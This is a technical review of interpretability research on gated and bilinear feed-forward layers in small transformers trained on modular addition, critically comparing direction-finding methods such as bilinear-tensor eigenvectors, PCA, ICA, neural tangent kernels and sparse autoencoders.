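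The gated networks do not have this accuracy problem in the main experiment, where the GLU averaged 99.4%. The published accuracies for the MoE-GLU conflict, with one table listing 99.4% and another 90.8%. Both tables appear to describe the same networks, since both list 2.6% accuracy once the feed-forward output is removed.

The GLU neurons' score is also inconsistent. It is 0.17 in the main results but 0.07 where Smithline and Mascioli compare it with Fourier structure in the layer's weights. The lower value may come from an earlier set of GLU networks with a different width, as the paper includes results for both sets. The effect has the same direction with either value, but its size differs. At 0.17 the average neuron still has clear structure, while 0.07 is not far above the 0.04 expected of white noise.

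### Whether the network uses the components

Smithline and Mascioli did test the feed-forward layer as a whole and found that the networks need it. Setting its output to zero reduced accuracy to 1.4% in the GLU networks and 1.3% in the dense ones, close to the 0.9% expected from guessing. The layer also contributes 88% to 99% of the correct answer's logit across the four designs.

They did not remove individual components. By contrast, Sager and colleagues removed the strongest input frequencies from their networks and used randomly drawn frequencies as a control. Without a similar test on the components, the GLU results show that orderly directions exist in the hidden vector, but not that these directions are the circuit.

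### Other experiments on multiplicative layers

No independent group seems to have repeated the measurement on gated neurons. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*. They trained small networks without attention to add modulo 97, and compared bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU (GELU-gated) layers with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid layers. For each candidate answer, they took the logit on all pairs (a, b), applied a two-dimensional Fourier transform and measured how widely the power was spread across frequencies.

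They measured the entropy of the power spectrum and report 3.5 for bilinear networks and less than 2.0 for ReLU networks. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 33 equally strong terms and fewer than eight. A single wave in a + b accounts for two terms, so the bilinear networks would have roughly 16 frequencies and the ReLU networks fewer than four. The pattern was the same modulo 113.

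Nema and colleagues consider the bilinear result better because a perfect addition table has its power spread evenly over all 97 terms. They describe the ReLU networks as memorising a few isolated frequencies. That is hard to accept, since the circuit Nanda and colleagues found uses only a few frequencies to add pairs that were not in its training data. The measurement still suggests that multiplicative networks may use more frequencies than ReLU networks do, whereas under the rotation account both use the same sparse circuit.

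The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, because 16 frequencies would need 32 directions and the GLU of Smithline and Mascioli has almost all its variance in ten directions. Differences in training may explain this. Nema and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, stopped once validation accuracy reached 99.9%, and used a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 1.0. According to He and colleagues, weight decay removes the weaker frequencies late in training, so networks trained with less weight decay should keep more of them. Because Nema and colleagues analysed logits, their results can't show how the frequencies are distributed over neurons.

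They did look at single neurons in another task. The network had to output the sum of two products, one of x₁ with x₂ and one of x₂ with x₃, where each x is a block of 16 inputs. In the bilinear network, many neurons were inactive, and every active neuron specialised in one of the two products. Most ReLU neurons responded to all three blocks. Contrary to what one might expect from the GLU, multiplication can thus make neurons easier to read when the task consists of separate products.

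Nema and colleagues penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights in this experiment. That penalty changes when the neurons are rotated, and it favours networks with many weights at zero, so it encourages alignment with single neurons. Ordinary weight decay, which Smithline and Mascioli used, does not encourage this alignment in a bilinear layer.

Gated neurons can also, mathematically, be orderly in modular addition. If both factors of a neuron are cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), it is a squared neuron, and its average over pairs with the same sum is a constant plus a pure wave in a + b. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) cites an exact solution to modular addition for networks with squared activations, and reports that neurons in its own trained networks mostly follow one frequency each, whether learning was sudden or steady. Gated layers could learn the same solution. If their neurons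 are disordered, it is because training reached a different solution out of many possible ones, and which one it reaches may depend on weight decay, width and the starting weights.

Smithline and Mascioli limit their claims to small algorithmic tasks and one-layer transformers. They do not claim that their effects would be the same size in large language models, where computation can also move between layers. Most of the open questions about this small setting could be answered without training new networks. The project's trained networks have been public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since May 2026, and computing the summed spectrum and the power-weighted neuron average takes only one pass over the 12,769 pairs for each network.

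## Reading gated layers from their weights

Plots of single neurons and principal components both require axes for the hidden vector. An analyst can study a bilinear layer (a gated layer without σ) without these axes, because the weights alone determine how each pair of inputs contributes to each output. The analyst can then look for a circuit in the map from input to output, regardless of the neurons in between.

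### One matrix for each output

Let w and v be the two sets of incoming weights of a bilinear neuron. Its activation is

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ (w vᵀ) x

where w vᵀ is a matrix with one entry for every pair of input coordinates. The entry in row j and column k is the weight on the product xⱼxₖ. Any output of the layer is a weighted sum of neurons, so it has the same form:

output = xᵀ Q x, with Q = c₁w₁v₁ᵀ + c₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

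where c₁, c₂ and so on are the outgoing weights. Stacking the matrices Q of all output coordinates gives a three-dimensional array called the bilinear tensor. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs it has about 2.1 million entries. Neurons no longer appear in it, because Q sums over them.

Since xⱼxₖ = xₖxⱼ, the entries Qⱼₖ and Qₖⱼ affect the output only through their sum. Replacing Q with its symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, therefore leaves the output unchanged. Two different symmetric matrices never give the same output for every x, so the layer's function determines this symmetric part.

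A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂ and so on with real eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. In terms of these,

xᵀ Q x = λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

For this output, the layer takes the dot product of x with each eigenvector, squares it, and adds up the squares weighted by the eigenvalues, so no term contains two different eigenvectors.

Suppose that a layer has to compute x₁² − x₂². Two neurons that each square one input can do this, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. But because

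x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)

a single neuron that multiplies the sum by the difference does the same job. The entries of Q are as follows:

| | x₁x₁ | x₁x₂ | x₂x₁ | x₂x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two squaring neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| one product neuron | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| either layer, symmetric part | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Different sets of neurons can compute the same function, but they all give the same symmetric matrix. Its eigenvectors lie along the x₁ and x₂ axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. Training need not produce neurons that match these eigenvectors. If each neuron's weights are scaled to minimise the sum of their squares, the total is 6 for the two squaring neurons and 4.8 for the product neuron, so weight decay favours the product neuron.

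Modular addition needs this very expression. With constant attention, the layer receives the sum of two points on a circle at each key frequency, p = cos(wa) + cos(wb) and q = sin(wa) + sin(wb), and

p² − q² = 2 cos(w(a+b)) · (1 + cos(w(a−b)))

2pq = 2 sin(w(a+b)) · (1 + cos(w(a−b)))

The eigenvectors of the first output are the p and q axes, and those of the second are the two diagonals between them. The logit of a candidate answer c combines both outputs, and its eigenvectors lie at half the angle wc, the same relation as between the phases in a dense layer. So each frequency should contribute one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size to every logit, with eigenvectors that rotate within a fixed plane as c changes. A network with five frequencies would have ten nonzero eigenvalues per logit.

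The eigenvectors themselves deserve less trust than the matrix. They are perpendicular by construction, although the same output also equals

(1.25x₁ + 0.75x₂)² − (0.75x₁ + 1.25x₂)²

whose two directions are far from perpendicular. If the network's features were these two directions, the eigenvectors would miss them. As in PCA, ties also allow mixing, here when two frequencies contribute equally to a logit.

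### Image classifiers and a small language model

*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) turns this algebra into a method and applies it to trained networks. If the analyst knows which outputs matter, such as the ten logits of a digit classifier, the method forms Q for each output and computes its eigenvectors. Otherwise, it flattens the tensor into a matrix with one row per output coordinate and one column per pair of inputs, then applies the singular value decomposition. This gives a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix, which the analyst can also split into eigenvectors.

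The first test used small networks with one bilinear layer, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit differed much from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two to the bottom curve. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that ten eigenvectors per digit were enough to keep accuracy within 1% of the full network. The leading eigenvectors were also unusually consistent for features of separately trained networks, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs.

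Part of this order comes from the training procedure. If no noise is added to the training images, the eigenvectors have large weights on stray pixels near the edge. Weight decay shrinks many small eigenvalues towards zero, so how few remain large depends partly on its strength.

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the eigenvectors matter to the classifier by building masks from them and adding the masks to the images. These masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with shuffled pixels.

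Pearce and colleagues also tested their method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge in which researchers had to work out how a classifier labelled MNIST images. The rule was to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Their method doesn't apply to the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same task. They took the difference between the two logits as the output and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target picture. The method needed neither the training images nor a hint about what to look for.

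The recovery is convincing, but the task suits the method perfectly. A squared similarity gives the same result for a picture and its negative, so a single eigenvector can express the whole rule. The same property can make other eigenvectors ambiguous, because one can respond to two unrelated patterns, one with each sign. In the earlier version, an eigenvector for the digit 1 appeared to combine strokes with two different slants.

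When Pearce and colleagues analysed an MNIST model without starting from known outputs, the strongest output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. They judged these shared directions no easier to interpret than the digit-by-digit results.

The middle layers of a language model have no short list of meaningful outputs, so Pearce and colleagues used the features found by sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large set. In a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories, they found an output feature that raises the probability of positive words such as "good" after a negation. It becomes active when a feature for "not" or "never" is active at the same time as one that would otherwise promote negative words, and neither has much effect by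 itself.

Such a circuit multiplies two inputs, and a product is a difference of squares:

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

One would therefore expect one positive and one negative eigenvalue of similar size, and the two outliers in the spectrum were 0.62 and −0.66. The activation computed from their eigenvectors alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, so it accounted for a little under half of the variance. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

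A broader survey covered three transformers with up to 335 million parameters. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and for most features two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75. But these numbers depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training it 16 times as long raised the mean correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. A high correlation therefore requires both a simple interaction in the layer and well-trained output features. Training the autoencoder requires data, even though computing the eigenvectors does not.

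### Work since 2024

The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) calls interpretability the least developed stage it covers, apart from tokenization. It identifies only three substantive contributions to interpretability, including the work on bilinear layers.

In a small language model trained on the same amount of data, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU. The gap vanished when both had the same training time. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a new gate function meant to match SwiGLU's performance while keeping the weight spectra readable.

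*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the algebra to whole transformers by combining bilinear layers with a bilinear form of attention, so that one large tensor describes the entire model. That tensor is too big to write out for a deep network, but it breaks down into the tensors of the separate layers. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) applies quadratic forms to recorded activations instead, so the approach can be used on models without bilinear layers. A successor, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), reports that separately trained autoencoders find the same subspace but different individual directions within it.

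Nema and colleagues ask whether training keeps the components of Q apart. They suppose that gradient descent moves Q towards a target matrix, and that Q already has the same singular vectors as the target. Then the strength c of each component obeys

dc/dt = −(α² + β²)(c − s)

where s is its strength in the target, and α and β measure how strongly the two weight matrices already represent it. No other component's strength appears in the equation, so each one grows separately. The argument would explain why the components of Q can be tidy when the neurons are not. However, it assumes the alignment instead of deriving it, and a network trained on modular addition minimises its prediction error, not its distance from a known matrix.

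### The weight test on modular addition

Smithline and Mascioli used the tensor to support their claim that gating rotates the Fourier circuit out of the neuron basis. Their test has five steps:

1. Form the tensor from W_gate, W_up and W_down, leaving out the gate's nonlinearity.
2. Flatten it into a matrix with 128 rows and 128 × 128 = 16,384 columns, and compute its singular value decomposition. Each of the ten leading right singular vectors, reshaped, is a 128 × 128 interaction matrix V.
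3. Let E be the matrix whose 113 rows are the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 112. Compute E V Eᵀ, which has one entry for every pair (a, b).
4. Average the entries with the same a + b modulo 113, and compute the Fourier concentration of the resulting 113 numbers.
5. Average the scores of the ten singular vectors, and then those of the five training runs. In the MoE-GLU, do this for each expert first.

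| | ten leading singular vectors of the weights | neurons of the same networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLU | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.07 |
| MoE-GLU | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.18 |

The weights score about three-quarters of the maximum on a scale that appears to end at 0.5. (The GLU's neuron score is the one that conflicts with the 0.17 in the main results.) An ideal circuit with five frequencies would fill the ten singular vectors exactly. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that the test directly demonstrates the rotation.

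The left-out nonlinearity is the first difficulty. GELU splits exactly into two parts:

GELU(z) = z/2 + r(z)

where r(z) has the same value for z and −z. The tensor captures the first part, apart from the factor of one half, and misses r entirely. When z is 0.1, the first part is 0.05 and r is only 0.004. When z is 3, both are about 1.5. The approximation is therefore good if the gate's inputs stay close to zero and poor if they are large, and Smithline and Mascioli do not report their size. Replacing GELU(z) with z/2 in the trained networks and measuring how many sums they still get right would settle the matter.

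Pearce and colleagues removed the gate's nonlinearity in this way from TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, but gradually, while continuing to train the model. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained equally long with the gate intact, so pretrained gated models can become bilinear with a modest increase in loss. But retraining changes the weights, so the result doesn't show that the original model's tensor described what it computed.

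A second difficulty is that the embeddings could produce much of the score by themselves. If E contains waves at only a few frequencies, so does E V Eᵀ, whatever V is. If E contains five equally strong frequencies, with the cosines and sines along perpendicular vectors of equal length, a random V would score 0.23 on average on the published scale. With three such frequencies, it would average 0.31. The measured 0.38 exceeds both, but by much less than it exceeds the 0.07 used for comparison. Smithline and Mascioli report no such baseline, though computing it would require only the trained embeddings and random feed-forward weights.

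The third step also leaves out attention. At the equals sign, the feed-forward layer receives the embeddings of a and b through the attention heads, whose weight matrices can change their directions. E V Eᵀ therefore describes how the layer would combine two raw embeddings, which may differ from how it combines its actual inputs. Multiplying the embeddings by each head's matrices first would correct this.

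A smaller problem is that Smithline and Mascioli build the tensor from the raw weights and do not mention taking the symmetric part. Averaging over pairs with the same sum later removes the irrelevant antisymmetric part, because (a, b) and (b, a) fall into the same group, but only after it has influenced which singular vectors rank among the top ten. In the single product neuron above, the irrelevant part accounts for half of the sum of squared entries, so two layers with the same function could receive different scores.

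Even a perfect version of the test could not establish a rotation, because the tensor sums over neurons and is therefore the same for every set of neurons that computes the same function. The layer with two squaring neurons and the layer with one product neuron have the same symmetric matrix, but no rotation can turn a two-entry hidden vector into a one-entry vector. A layer could also contain pairs of neurons with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights. These pairs would cancel in the tensor but could add any amount of disorder to the hidden activations, although weight decay would tend to remove them.

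A high score is evidence that the weights combine the two numbers in an orderly way. Showing that the hidden activations contain the same waves along rotated axes requires examining those activations.

### Singular vectors of ordinary transformer weights

Most language models have no bilinear layers, but any weight matrix has singular vectors. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used them to analyze the attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, a dense language model from 2019. For each head, they decomposed the matrix that determines which tokens the head attends to and the matrix that determines what it copies from them. For each feed-forward layer, they decomposed the input and output matrices separately, with the biases included.

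They then gave every singular direction a mask value between 0 and 1 and trained these values, keeping the model's weights fixed. The training objective rewarded predictions close to the original model's and penalised the sum of the mask values. Except in the matrices that control attention, they replaced the masked-out part with activity from a similar prompt with a different correct answer, rather than with zeros, so that later layers still received plausible input.

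The three tasks were completing a sentence with the right name ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"), choosing "he" or "she" after a person's name, and completing a year so that it is later than one already mentioned.

| task | directions removed | accuracy, masked and full model | exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | 91% | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| pronoun | 97% | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |
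| year | 95% | not given | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is strong. Ahmad and colleagues also describe the effect of pruning on the year task as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with an exact-match score of 0.33. The learned masks did reproduce the model's predictions better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values or a random selection of directions.

One attention direction shows why the size of a singular value is a poor guide. Its singular value of 22.07 was more than twice that of any other pronoun direction listed, and it promotes words such as "her" and "herself". But its mask value was almost zero, because its average activation was nearly the same in "he" contexts (0.755) and "she" contexts (0.774). Weights show what a direction would do if it were active, but not whether its activity varies with the input. The eigenvalues of a bilinear layer have the same limitation.

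Ahmad and colleagues also replaced each pronoun direction's activation with its average in contexts of the other gender. This flipped 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Both rates reached 100% only when the researchers amplified the directions fivefold, well beyond their normal strength in the model.

The directions they interpret in detail belong to attention heads. Feed-forward layers are harder to treat this way because the nonlinearity acts between the two matrices. Two perpendicular directions of the input matrix can feed the same neurons, and GELU then mixes them. The decomposition therefore doesn't split a dense layer into independent computations the way eigenvectors do for each output of a bilinear layer.

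## Methods that choose directions by something other than variance

PCA is the wrong tool if the directions with the most variance are not the ones the network uses, if several features have the same variance, or if the features' directions are not orthogonal. Other methods choose directions by their effect on later layers, by the distribution of values along them, by the outcome of an intervention, or by how few of them are active at once. These methods take more compute than PCA, and some need gradients or billions of tokens.

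### Whitening first

The Local Interaction Basis and independent component analysis both begin by whitening the activations. The analyst runs PCA, drops the components with almost no variance, and divides each of the rest by its standard deviation, so that every remaining direction has the same variance.

Whitening also makes the directions of uncorrelated features perpendicular, whatever the angle between them was. Take the earlier layer that carries two waves A and B, equally strong, along directions 60 degrees apart. PCA returned the mixtures 0.866(A + B) and 0.5(B − A). Their standard deviations are 0.866 and 0.5, so whitening gives A + B and B − A, and a rotation by 45 degrees then separates the waves:

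((A + B) − (B − A)) / √2 = √2 A

((A + B) + (B − A)) / √2 = √2 B

The analyst can't identify this rotation from variance alone and needs a second criterion. The axes found this way need not be perpendicular in the original space, so the whole procedure can be more than a rotation of the neurons.

Whitening is risky when most directions have almost no variance. In Smithline and Mascioli's GLU, ten components hold 100.0% of the variance, to one decimal place. Whitening all 340 components would give the other 330 the same weight as the circuit.

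### Choosing axes by their effect on the next layer

Bushnaq and colleagues designed the Local Interaction Basis to find the directions on which later computation depends. It assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, and it works backwards from the output:

1. Choose several points in the network. At the last one, run PCA and keep its axes without rescaling.
2. Move back one point and whiten the activations there.
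3. For every input x, compute the Jacobian J(x). Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of feature i at the following point with respect to whitened component j.
4. Average JᵀJ over all inputs and compute the eigenvectors. These are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix.
5. Use the eigenvectors as axes, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply the rest by the square roots of their eigenvalues. Repeat from step 2 for the preceding point.

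A direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the next point in the network gets an eigenvalue of zero, so the method drops it. Two features can still tie if their effects are equally strong. Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that these axes would also give the sparsest interactions between layers, but they have not proved it.

If the step to the following point is linear, J is the same for every input. If the axes at the following point are also perpendicular and unscaled, the method returns the principal components of the linear map's output. A possible shortcut for a one-layer transformer is therefore to multiply the hidden vector by W_down and then by the matrix that produces the logits, and run PCA on the resulting 113 numbers per input.

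The shortcut makes a large difference for the idealised ReLU neurons of Yip and colleagues. In a group with one frequency, the three largest components contain no wave in a + b. If the phases are evenly spread, the output weights cancel all three, and only the waves in a + b reach the logits. The logits of any network that adds correctly must depend on a + b, so finding these waves in the logits is weaker evidence than finding them in the hidden vector, although the number of frequencies is still informative.

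Bushnaq and colleagues tested the full method on the same five modular addition transformers as PCA, again in the residual stream (the vector that each token carries from layer to layer) rather than the hidden neurons. They inspected the first 25 directions between attention and the feed-forward layer and counted those that are affected by earlier layers but have no effect on later ones. Across all five networks, they report about 14 such directions for PCA and 3 for their method. They call the count rough, and they list 15 PCA directions by number. None of these principal components was among the first 15, so an analyst who looked only at the ten largest would not have encountered any.

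The new axes were not clearly purer in frequency. Out of 30 directions per network, these had more than 90% of their variance in a single wave:

| network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Interaction Basis | 14 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 13 |
| PCA | 16 | 13 | 18 | 16 | 5 |

The methods tie in three networks, and the fifth accounts for the whole advantage.

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how sparsely directions interact by estimating each direction's influence on every direction at the next point in the network, then deleting the weakest connections as long as accuracy stayed above 99.9%. Their directions always needed fewer connections than PCA directions across attention, but across the feed-forward layer they needed fewer in only three of the five networks.

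The method did better on small image classifiers with two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons, where it does act on neurons. It needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer and every training run. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several.

The method failed on GPT-2 Small. A token's position in the text explains about 97% of the variance in the first four directions, but PCA finds much the same directions. Most of the others had no clear meaning, and the interactions were only slightly sparser than with PCA, if at all. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models have more features than dimensions, which would violate the method's basic assumption. Computing the Jacobians for 512,000 tokens took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU.

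### The empirical neural tangent kernel

Gradients with respect to the weights offer another criterion. For a candidate answer c with score f_c, the empirical neural tangent kernel of two inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights W of (∂f_c(x)/∂W) · (∂f_c(x′)/∂W)

K(x, x′) is large and positive if the weight changes that raise the score on x also raise it on x′. With N inputs, K is an N × N matrix, and each eigenvector assigns one number to every input. An eigenvector is therefore a pattern over the data, like a single neuron's activations across the inputs, rather than a direction in the hidden vector.

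*Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* tests whether the leading eigenvectors match known features. In the network with squared activations, trained to add modulo 29, the eigenvalues fall into two blocks of 56, separated by sharp drops. The first block spans waves in *a* and waves in *b*, and the second spans waves in *a* + *b* and waves in *a* − *b*. Each of these four families has 28 dimensions, so a perfect match would score 28. The score is 27.54 for waves in *a* in the first block and 26.53 for waves in *a* + *b* in the second. Random vectors score about 1.8.

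Only the second match is evidence of learning. The kernel contains a factor that is zero unless two inputs share a or b, and this is enough to make the first block match before training. The overlap between the second block and the waves in a + b starts small and grows fastest around the time grokking begins.

An analyst can also restrict the sum to the weights of one matrix. For W_down in a one-layer transformer, the tangent kernel is then a constant times the dot product of the two hidden vectors, h(x) · h(x′). The eigenvectors of this kernel matrix are, up to length, the projections of the hidden vectors onto the principal components from uncentred PCA, which does not subtract the mean.

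In one result directly relevant to PCA, a transformer with a dense layer and trained attention learned to add modulo 29 using two frequencies. The first five eigenvectors for W_down contained the waves cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb) at both frequencies, apparently mixed with a constant, and scored 3.90 out of 4. The waves in a + b appeared only in the next four eigenvectors, which scored 3.94.

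With five frequencies, the same order would put ten principal components ahead of the first wave in a + b, so keeping ten components, as Smithline and Mascioli did, could leave out the addition circuit entirely. But their networks may order the components differently or use fewer frequencies.

A test on Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, compared the method with PCA at finding 14 grammatical properties of the predicted next word, such as whether it is a noun or a past-tense verb. The dataset contained only 1,024 passages, and each method supplied 25 directions per layer. The best kernel eigenvector beat the best principal component on 13 of the 14 properties, usually by a small margin. For plural words, the eigenvector scored 0.80 and the principal component 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

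However, the kernel for W_down uses the hidden neurons as well as gradients, while the PCA baseline used the residual stream, so part of the advantage could come from the part of the model being analysed rather than from the use of gradients. The paper also calls its results "correlational, not causal".

Storing all the gradients is impossible for large models. For 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million weights, they would take up 40,000 gigabytes. An iterative algorithm avoids this by multiplying vectors by the kernel without constructing the full kernel. Finding k eigenvectors takes about 2k of these products.

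### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) rotates the whitened activations until the values along each axis are as far as possible from a normal distribution. The idea is that mixing independent signals makes them look more normal, so the least normal axes should be the unmixed signals. One measure of the distance is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of a signal with mean 0 and variance 1, minus 3:

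| signal | excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| normal distribution | 0 |
| equal mixture of five waves | −0.3 |
| equal mixture of two waves | −0.75 |
| single wave | −1.5 |
| square wave | −2 |

If an axis has a share p of its power at one frequency and the rest at another, its excess kurtosis is −1.5(p² + (1 − p)²), which is furthest from zero when all the power is at one frequency. ICA can therefore separate two equally strong frequencies, whereas PCA returns an arbitrary or evenly mixed pair of axes. ICA can't fix the phase within one frequency, because cos(ws + θ) has the same kurtosis for every θ, but this ambiguity is harmless.

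Waves in a + b are not strictly independent, since the same sum determines all of them. For two waves, this affects the kurtosis only if one frequency is three times the other modulo 113, up to sign. Among the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network, 14 and 42 are such a pair. Adding a little of frequency 42 makes a wave at 14 more like a square wave, so ICA based on kurtosis alone would choose an axis with about 7% of its power at 42. That axis would be slightly impure, but far better than an even mixture of the two frequencies.

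ICA cannot separate two or more normally distributed signals from one another. It also returns no more directions than there are dimensions, so it can't resolve superposition.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, made ICA practical for language models, whose features tend to be rare and therefore have large positive kurtosis. The standard algorithm stops only when every axis has settled, so a few unsettled axes can keep it from finishing. With a million activations per layer, it succeeded in 2 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han scaled every activation vector to length 1 and accepted a layer once 95% of its axes had settled, which raised the number of successful layers to 10. For the remaining layers, they reduced the number of components.

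The scaling is unsuitable for modular addition because the length of the hidden vector can vary with a and b. Dividing by that length then multiplies each wave by another function of the input, which can create frequencies that the layer does not contain.

Liu and Han then labelled 150 randomly chosen components from three language models by hand and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts and found that the results supported 121 and partly supported 6. The audit covered only ICA components, so it can't show whether principal components would have done worse. Liu and Han also trained classifiers that could use only a few directions, and the classifiers consistently did better with ICA than with PCA.

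An earlier paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), rated its dictionary features far more interpretable than directions found by ICA or PCA or chosen at random. Liu and Han point out that the ICA baseline used an unoptimised implementation. Their own experiments cover token embeddings and the residual stream, so whether ICA is useful for the hidden neurons of a feed-forward layer remains untested.

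### Learning a rotation from a causal hypothesis

In distributed alignment search, the analyst begins with a hypothesis about a variable that the layer computes, and looks for the subspace that holds it. For modular addition, the variable could be the sum s. The procedure takes two inputs, for example (70, 60) with the sum 17 and (10, 20) with the sum 30. It replaces part of the first hidden vector with the corresponding part of the second:

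h_new = h₁ + V Vᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

where the columns of V are m perpendicular directions of length 1. If the subspace contains everything the network uses to represent the sum, the network should now answer 30. Gradient descent adjusts V over many pairs of inputs until the predicted answers appear as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay fixed.

The hypothesis can also concern a single frequency. Swapping only the plane for frequency 14 should give candidate c the score

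cos(w₁₄(30 − c)) + the sum of cos(wₖ(17 − c)) over the other key frequencies k

if all frequencies count equally and w is again 2πk/113. Each frequency has a different effect on the scores, so this method can separate planes even when their variances are equal. As with PCA, the axes within a plane are arbitrary, because swapping the plane has the same effect whichever axes describe it.

The method needs a specific hypothesis and a separate search for each one. The number of swapped directions, m, must also be small, because swapping all 512 dimensions transfers the layer's entire computation and so can't show where the sum is. Even with ten directions, the search has 10 × 502 = 5,020 free parameters, so the analyst should test the result on sums that were not used in the search.

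A successful swap can still be misleading. Suppose neuron 1 carries a wave but has no outgoing weight, and neuron 2 has a large outgoing weight but is always zero, so neither affects the output. Suppose also that the search chooses the direction (1, 1)/√2. If the wave's value is 0.2 on the first input and 1 on the second, the swap adds half the difference, 0.4, to both neurons. Neuron 2 then changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, but through a path that is inactive on ordinary inputs.

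### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder can find more features than there are neurons. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of z. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec, usually scaled to length 1, is its direction. The penalty favours explanations with few active features, which suits superposition.

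It does not suit the waves of modular addition, which are active on almost every input. Consider a layer with five frequencies, whose ten waves have amplitude 1 and lie along perpendicular directions of length 1, and ignore everything that does not depend on a + b. Describing a hidden vector by its waves costs, on average,

5 × (4/π) ≈ 6.4

in units of the penalty. A dictionary with 113 features, one for each sum, needs only one active feature per input, at a cost of √5 ≈ 2.2. Both descriptions reconstruct the layer perfectly, so training should prefer the second if the dictionary is large enough. Each feature would then respond to a single sum, with its power spread evenly over all 56 frequencies and a Fourier concentration of 0.02. The dictionary would show that the layer distinguishes the sums while hiding the algorithm that computes them.

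The other drawback of sparse autoencoders is that they take a lot of data and computation to train. According to Liu and Han, each one in the public collection Gemma Scope was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* did not train a sparse autoencoder for comparison because its 65,000 tokens were probably too few.

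A transcoder has the same form, but it learns to predict the feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input x through sparse features. Each feature has an input direction and an output direction, and the transcoder does not use the layer's hidden neurons. This is attractive for a gated layer, whose neurons may be hard to interpret.

A transcoder learns to imitate the layer, but it need not work the same way. A ReLU transcoder has no multiplication, so it has to approximate the product of two inputs with many clipped sums. Its features could be sparse and its predictions accurate even though the gated layer computes the product directly. So an analyst who finds many separate features in the transcoder can't conclude that the layer has many separate parts.

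### Semi-nonnegative factorisation

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) works directly on the hidden neurons of feed-forward layers. It arranges the activations in a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per input, and approximates it as

A ≈ Z Y

Each column of Z is a feature, which is a combination of neurons with positive or negative weights. The entries of Y cannot be negative, so each activation vector is a sum of features in different amounts, with none subtracted. To reduce the squared error, the algorithm alternates between computing the best Z for a given Y and improving Y for a given Z.

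PCA requires perpendicular features but allows negative amounts. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation forbids negative numbers in both matrices, so it cannot represent the many activations that are negative, including some from gated layers. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) adds a penalty on the amounts, on the assumption that any one input contains only a few concepts.

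The sign constraint makes waves harder to represent. A cosine is negative half the time, so one feature can't represent it. A full circle needs at least three features, for example along directions 120 degrees apart. The amount of each feature then rises and falls once per cycle and is zero for a third of the cycle. This signal has a Fourier concentration of 0.96, so a good factorisation would still reveal the frequencies.

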